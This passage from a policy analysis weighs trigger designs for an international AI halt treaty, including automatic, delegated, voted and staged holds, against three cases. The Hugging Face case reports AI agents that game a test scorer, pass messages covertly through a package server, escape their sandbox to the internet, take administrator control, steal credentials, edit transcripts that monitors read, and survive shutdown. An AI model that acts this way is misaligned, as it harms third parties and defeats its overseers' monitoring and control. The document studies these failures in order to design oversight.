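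None of this is ready, and Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they survey need years of research. In November 2024 they thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The processor must also resist engineers of the state where it is located, who have physical access and a strong motive to extract its secrets. Some designs would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Until such hardware exists, inspectors can do part of its job by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but they cannot switch anything off from abroad.

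### A hold in stages

An automatic trigger is fast, an official can weigh evidence, and a vote is the most legitimate way to authorize a long halt, so it makes sense to use them one after another. In one workable sequence, a short halt starts automatically, and extending it requires first an official's approval and then a vote.

| Time | Who acts | What happens | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
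| Day 0 | Evaluators record a reading above the threshold | All training runs above the treaty's compute limit stop within 24 hours | The hold starts anyway |
| Day 10 | The Director-General, advised by experts | She confirms the hold or lifts it, with published reasons | The hold continues |
| Day 30 | The parties' council | A majority can extend the hold for 90 days | The hold ends |
| Day 120 | The parties' council | A larger majority can extend it again | The halt ends |

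Under the activation formula C/(C + L), a halt of a few days should require less evidence than one of a few months because it costs less. Suppose a government puts the loss L at twice the cost C of an unneeded 90-day halt, which makes its threshold 33%. If costs rise in proportion to time, a 10-day hold costs a ninth as much, and the threshold falls to (1/9) / (1/9 + 2), or about 5%. For 30 days it is about 14%. On the figures used earlier, one alarm puts the probability of danger at 27%, which would justify the first two stages for this government but not the extension.

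This calculation makes short holds look better than they are, for two reasons. A hold has fixed costs, such as restarting a cluster, that don't shrink with its length. It also prevents the loss only if the parties go on to deal with a real danger, so L should be smaller if they are likely to let the hold lapse. Still, the thresholds for 10 and 90 days are far enough apart that they would differ even after some correction. Developers can limit their losses from an interruption by saving a checkpoint and resuming from it, and they can use the time for other work. By Amodei's account in The Straits Times, postponing Anthropic's next training run helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

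The Director-General needs at least about ten days, because METR estimates that one evaluation takes one to two weeks or more. If she has an independent second test with the error rates assumed earlier, she can lift 95% of the unneeded holds on day 10, which cuts their average length from 30 days to about 11. But if she relied on that test alone, she would also lift 10% of the holds on dangerous models, so her experts would have to examine why the two results differed.

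The default on day 10 is the most debatable. If the hold ended whenever the official said nothing, a government could lift it by keeping her silent, which takes less pressure than getting her to sign a false statement. If the hold continues, her indecision could delay developers, but only for another 20 days, so this seems the smaller risk. On day 30 the default has to change so that silence ends the hold, because the parties would have very little obligation to obey a halt that ran for months on one official's silence.

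### How parties could abuse the hold

Holds that need no vote could recur, and six ten-day holds in a year would stop frontier training for 60 days without the council ever meeting. The drafters might limit such holds to 30 days in any twelve months, but a state planning a dangerous run could then provoke false alarms until the allowance was used up, and train afterward. It would be safer to bar a second hold on the same evidence and give each kind of indicator its own allowance. A stolen model could then still trigger a hold after a faulty benchmark had used up the allowance for benchmarks.

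The treaty may also let any party's inspectors certify a reading, so that a timid evaluator cannot keep the trigger from firing. A single state could then start a hold for no good reason. Under the chemical weapons convention, the Executive Council can consider charging an abusive accuser for the inspection, but money is a weak deterrent in AI. If a company rents 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, ten idle days cost it $60 million, which a rival government might think cheap. The test ban treaty has a better penalty, since its council can suspend an abuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. But a state that expects punishment whenever its suspicion proves wrong will stay quiet, and the trigger will never be used. The penalty should therefore depend on whether a tribunal finds that the state acted in bad faith, not on whether the inspectors found anything.

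A hold timed to hurt a rival is harder to punish, because the alarm may be genuine. Suppose one company finishes training a model on 1 March, and its foreign competitor is due to finish on 10 March. On 2 March the first company's government reports a reading that it has known about for weeks. The 30-day hold formally applies to everyone equally, but it delays the competitor's finish until 9 April and gives the first company more than a month to sell its model without competition. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a one-month delay would matter for the same reason.

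The parties could reduce the gain by also applying the hold to recently finished models, as the retroactive rule suggested for circuit breakers would. The first company would then have to withdraw its new model, but customers would lose a service that might be harmless. A narrower version would let the company keep selling the model but not use it to build a successor. The treaty could also require states to report a reading within, say, 48 hours of learning of it, and treat a late report as evidence of bad faith. Intelligence agencies would resist this because the date they learned something can reveal how they learned it.

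The sequence could also fail as the snapback did in 2025, with one side denying that it had ever started. An AI treaty could name arbitrators to rule on whether a reading was valid, and keep the hold in force while they decided. If a state also rejected the arbitrators, whose role it had agreed to in the treaty, the others would know sooner than under Resolution 2231 that it was refusing to comply rather than disputing the rules.

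### Ending the halt

A 30-day hold can end on a fixed date. For a longer halt, Finke judges conditions for relaxing the limits by four tests: whether a condition tracks the real risk, whether everyone can tell that it has been met, how much freedom it leaves each state, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. He ranks the first test highest. A fixed date tracks the risk poorly, although everyone can tell when it has arrived. Developers who are confident that the parties won't renew the halt can spend it preparing for a larger training run, and lobbyists know exactly when to press governments.

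He describes the end of the halt as a series of increases in the compute limit, which the parties could approve one at a time as conditions are met. They could ask a council of experts whether researchers have solved specific problems on a list, like the lists of unsolved problems that mathematicians publish. One problem might be to find a method for proving that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. Governments could agree more easily on whether a listed problem had been solved than on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years. Any government can reject an answer to that second question, because governments weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently. However, the list might omit the danger that turned out to matter.

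Finke also wants each state to be able to leave on four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build, and he wants members to be able to respond if a state outside the treaty began to catch up. The period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one comparison. It fits the sequence above because a state that gave notice on the day a hold began would stay bound for about 120 days, until the first extension ran out.

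Without shared keys, Finke expects a state that breaks the agreement to lose mainly its reputation. With shared keys, a departing state would also need its former partners' signatures, or a way around them, to continue training. This requirement makes leaving hard enough to sustain a halt, but it is also the most likely reason a government would refuse shared keys.

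## Three AI cases tested against each trigger

This section assumes that a standby agreement had been in force since January 2026, with the United States and China among its parties. Two developments at American laboratories that year would have tested its trigger, one over a weekend and the other over six months. A third case, in which one state accuses another of hiding a training run, is hypothetical. The dates and findings in the real cases come from the companies and from outside investigators, while all claims about what a treaty would have done are inference.

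### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, closed environments with little or no internet access, but the agents could fetch software through an internal package server called Artifactory. The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on that server asking other agents for it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

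The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

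| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents exploit a flaw in the package server to reach the internet | One internal team at OpenAI saw signs of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server | OpenAI's incident responders |
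| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests on a rebuilt server | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public |

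Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI made the connection, as KQED reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system driving the attack from end to end, but the company did not know which model powered it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact under 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff.)

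OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack.

### When each trigger had its facts

An automatic trigger could respond to a developer losing control of its system. The Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce wants governments to escalate such cases before anyone confirms harm. Under a broad definition, OpenAI lost control by 26 May, when agents reached the internet against its rules. If the treaty required a break-in at another organisation, the date would be less clear. Other agents used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May, but they first extracted internal data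 from Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July. OpenAI didn't know about the extraction until 20 July, so a trigger with the narrow definition could not have fired before then.

The trigger failed without anyone needing to hide anything. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff linked the alert to agents using the package server as a message board and a way into the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period as a series of missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A treaty that relied on the developer's staff to find that the trigger had been met would have failed at the same point.

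OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. It claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it checked this against an attack it already understood, so the result doesn't show how often the monitoring would raise false alarms.

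Under a delegated trigger, the Director-General could have acted from 16 July, since a halt of the whole field doesn't require knowing whose agents did it. But she would have had good reason to wait, because if criminals had used a model that anyone can download, stopping new training would not have stopped them. With a power like WHO's to demand a reply within 24 hours, she could have asked every developer whether the agents were theirs. OpenAI would probably have answered in good faith that it knew of no connection, unless the rules also required it to search its network logs.

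Even on 21 July she would have relied on an incomplete account. OpenAI (2026) said that day that its models had gone after the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI had invited the investigators, who worked at its offices for six days in total. It set the scope of their work, which excluded the events of May and OpenAI's response, and it could redact non-public information. The investigators write that they knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting decisions but not their main conclusions. A treaty official with a right of access would depend less on a company's goodwill.

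Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, for example by making one command look like another. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators did not check OpenAI's report, so the two accounts have not been reconciled. An automatic trigger that relies on transcripts would need a record that agents can't edit.

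Governments had no clear right to learn about the attack. California's SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LawAI, a legal think tank, calls it "far from clear" whether the breach had to be reported under this law or similar ones in New York and Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside California's rules. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

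Even if a law had applied, it would have been open to dispute when the 15-day period began. If OpenAI "discovered" the incident on 27 June, the period would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the period would have ended on 4 August. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived.

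Governments could have voted on a halt as early as 21 July. Two days later, Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* quoted a White House official saying that Michael Kratsios was monitoring the situation. The United States could have vetoed a halt, and its opposition to international control in September suggests that it would have. Any government that wanted outside evidence first would have waited until 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

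The staged design might have worked better, but only with early reporting. If OpenAI had reported the 27 June alert within 48 hours, an automatic hold could have begun on 29 June. The Director-General would have reviewed the hold on day 10, 9 July, two days before the break-in. She might have lifted it, because OpenAI's responders found the agents' administrator access only after the agents had crashed the server, and a hold would have prevented the crash. If the hold had begun on 20 July instead, the council would have voted on day 30, 19 August, a week before the outside report.

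The hold would also have needed to cover tests, because the attack happened during one and an order to stop only training runs would have left the agents working. And 24 hours is an optimistic deadline for stopping everything. OpenAI began shutting down tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models. On 29 July, nine days after it began, it found another copy still running on its own computers.

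### One company's incident and the whole field

Stopping OpenAI's cyber tests on 27 June would have been right, though this is easier to see in hindsight. It would have lost OpenAI a few days of testing and probably prevented the break-in. A halt for every developer is much harder to justify, and the case for it depends on whether the others had the same weakness.

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and unusually persistent models. It had also switched off safeguards that protect its products. In later experiments, agents given the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If this explanation is right, a rival with properly isolated tests would have lost a month of work because of OpenAI's mistake.

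But OpenAI also writes that all current frontier models engage in reward hacking, earning high scores without doing tasks as intended. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

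The 44 incidents are evidence both for and against an automatic halt of the whole field. If each had set off its own 30-day hold, the holds would add up to 1,320 days. A field-wide trigger therefore needs to require more than a single breakout. It could require a similar failure at a second, unconnected developer, which would be evidence that the cause lies in common training methods rather than one company's server. That condition would have been met around the end of July 2026.

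Halting only the company that reports creates a different problem, because the company falls behind its rivals for being honest. Suppose a 30-day hold on 100,000 chips costs it $180 million (at $2.50 per chip-hour), and it thinks outsiders have a one-in-four chance of discovering an incident it hides. Hiding the incident is then cheaper on average unless discovery would cost more than $720 million, so the treaty would have to add a penalty of over $540 million to the hold itself. A field-wide halt reduces the reporting company's competitive disadvantage, but it gives every rival a reason to press the company to stay quiet.

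The best response on 20 July would probably have been to stop risky tests at OpenAI immediately, order every other developer to search its own logs, and impose a wider hold if a second company found the same problem. Instead, OpenAI acted alone. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was slowing model development while it overhauled its research systems.

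A wider hold would have had to leave existing models available to defenders. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the work because it contained real attack code, so the company ran an open model on its own computers. A halt on all AI use would have ruled out the open model too.

### AI-led research at Anthropic

The second case was a gradual change with no single event. By Anthropic's index, the share of AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but the company's September report found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. More automation had not clearly made research much faster, at least not yet.

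The date of an automatic halt would have depended heavily on the threshold and on how Claude's share grew between those two figures. Starting from 1% in mid-February, the share would have passed 10% in late April if it rose by the same number of points each month, or in late June if it grew at a constant percentage rate. It would have passed 25% in August either way. It would reach 50% in February 2027 on the first assumption, but would already have done so in September 2026 on the second. The treaty body would have learned of the earlier crossings only in September, unless Anthropic had to report monthly.

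A threshold based on the pace of progress would measure the danger more directly, but the evidence on pace conflicts. If the treaty set the threshold at a doubling, METR's later estimate of Anthropic's pace would be right at the threshold, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Drafters would have to specify whether the low, central or high figure counts. If they also required the doubling to last three months, to avoid false alarms, developers would make what used to be six months of progress before the trigger fired.

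Anthropic could have blocked either version without breaking a rule, because it controls both the index and the records. Outsiders can't tell whether the evidence it withheld from METR would have raised or lowered the estimate.

A Director-General could have acted on the published figures from September, but she would probably have convened experts, who would have advised her to wait, as WHO's committee did three times over Ebola in Congo. Each month's increase looks too small to justify a halt, and experts who accept one increase find it easier to accept the next. She could reduce this problem by asking the committee to state, at its first meeting, which reading would lead it to advise a halt. The members could still change their minds, but they would have to explain why.

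There would probably not even have been a vote. No government could cite an attack, China knew only what Anthropic had published, and the United States would have been voting to stop one of its leading companies because its research was going well.

The staged design also fits this case badly. A 25% threshold would have started a hold in August or September, and the Director-General would have had ten days to confirm it. But her experts would have had no suspect model to test, so the hold might have ended on day 30 with the question unresolved. A gentler sequence would suit gradual growth better. Inspectors could get access to the company's records at 10%, and a waiting period could apply at 25% before a new model helps build its successors. A hold could follow only if outsiders confirmed a faster pace.

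A halt in September would probably have been premature. METR's later estimate makes this a closer call, because if the pace has doubled, each month of waiting allows as much progress as two months did before. The case for demanding the records was already strong, since providing access would have burdened Anthropic much less than a halt.

### A hidden training run

Suppose that in 2027 state B accuses state A of training a frontier model on chips missing from the treaty's register. The treaty requires states to declare large runs, but nobody has activated a halt. B's evidence comes from an intercepted message and a source inside the project, and B refuses to reveal either.

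How much the accusation is worth depends on how far the other parties trust B. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the chance that A has a hidden run is 5% before anyone accuses it. B's intelligence service would detect a real run 70% of the time, and would honestly but wrongly report one 10% of the time when none existed. If B never lies, its accusation raises the probability to

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 27%.

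Now suppose that B also falsely accuses A 20% of the time when A is innocent and B's spies find nothing, in order to hurt a rival. B would then accuse A in 28% of the cases where A is innocent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), and the probability would rise only to about 12%.

An inspection changes these figures much more than an argument about B's honesty does. Suppose A would refuse inspectors 90% of the time if it were guilty, and 30% of the time if it were innocent but had military secrets at the site. Suppose also that inspectors would find a real run 80% of the time and never report one that did not exist.

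| What has happened | Probability of a hidden run if the parties trust B | Probability if they suspect B may lie |
|---|---|---|
| B has made the accusation | 27% | 12% |
| A then refuses an inspection | 53% | 28% |
| A admits inspectors, who find nothing | 1% | 0.4% |

A government that would halt at 5% would do so on the accusation alone, whether or not it trusted B. One that would halt at 33% would do so only if it trusted B and A refused an inspection. Neither would halt after a clean inspection.

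An automatic trigger would miss the run, because undeclared chips do not appear in the figures it uses. The treaty could instead have the trigger fire if A does not admit inspectors within, say, 24 hours. B could still use inspection requests to look inside A's military sites, so the treaty would need to limit what inspectors may see.

A Director-General could examine B's evidence without showing it to A. Like the IAEA, she would need her own evidence to check it against, such as electricity use or chip sales. B could block her by withholding its source, and A could do so by closing the site. Delay would favour A, since ten days of argument would let it finish roughly another sixth of a two-month run.

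A council vote could succeed within days if A were a small state with no powerful protector. If A were the United States or China, its veto would prevent a halt. Other governments would be asked to trust evidence they could not see, and they would remember Powell's presentation on Iraq.

The bigger problem is that a general halt would stop every declared run, including B's, while A's hidden run continued, so it would penalize the states that had kept to the treaty. This also affects how credible B is. A state that is ahead would lose heavily if its false accusation provoked a general halt, while a state that is behind might gain from one.

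The staged design should therefore start with an inspection. If A refused, a hold could apply to A's known data centres, and states that control chip production could stop supplying A. The other parties might still want a general halt if they thought a race with A was dangerous in itself, but they would have to accept that A might be the only one still training.

### Results by case and trigger

The dates for the two real cases follow from published accounts, except for the estimated crossings of Anthropic's index. All the judgements are inferences.

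| Case | Trigger | Earliest activation | Source of the information | Who could block it | Whether activation would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Automatic | 26 May on a broad definition, 20 July on a narrow one | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's staff, by misjudging an alert | Yes for OpenAI's tests, not for the whole field |
| Hugging Face attack | Delegated | 16 July, or 20 July with the source known | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI, by withholding logs | Yes for OpenAI, and arguably for the field after the other breakouts |
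| Hugging Face attack | Discretionary | 21 July, or 26 August with outside evidence | Public reports | The United States | Too late to prevent the attack, but possibly useful against the next |
| Hugging Face attack | Combined | 29 June with 48-hour reporting, otherwise 20 July | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's staff, or the Director-General on day 10 | Yes, if it covered tests and began with OpenAI |
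| AI-led research | Automatic | April to June at 10%, August at 25% | Anthropic's index | Anthropic, by changing the definition | Probably not |
| AI-led research | Delegated | September | Anthropic's report | Anthropic, by withholding records | Not in September, a closer call after METR's estimate |
| AI-led research | Discretionary | September, though a vote was unlikely | Anthropic's report | The United States or China | Not in September |
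| AI-led research | Combined | August at 25%, with monthly reporting | Anthropic's index, then inspectors | Anthropic, or the Director-General on day 10 | Yes for access to records, probably not for a hold |
| Hidden run | Automatic | Never, unless refusing an inspection counts | Declared chips, which exclude the run | State A, by hiding the chips | Only after a refusal, and only against A |
| Hidden run | Delegated | Days to weeks after the accusation | B's intelligence and the agency's own checks | B, by withholding evidence, or A, by refusing entry | Only if the agency's own evidence supports B |
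| Hidden run | Discretionary | Days against a small state, never against a veto holder | B's intelligence | Any veto holder | Not on the accusation alone |
| Hidden run | Combined | About 24 hours after A receives a request for inspection | A's refusal, or the inspectors | A, by admitting inspectors to the wrong site | Yes against A, but a general halt could help A |
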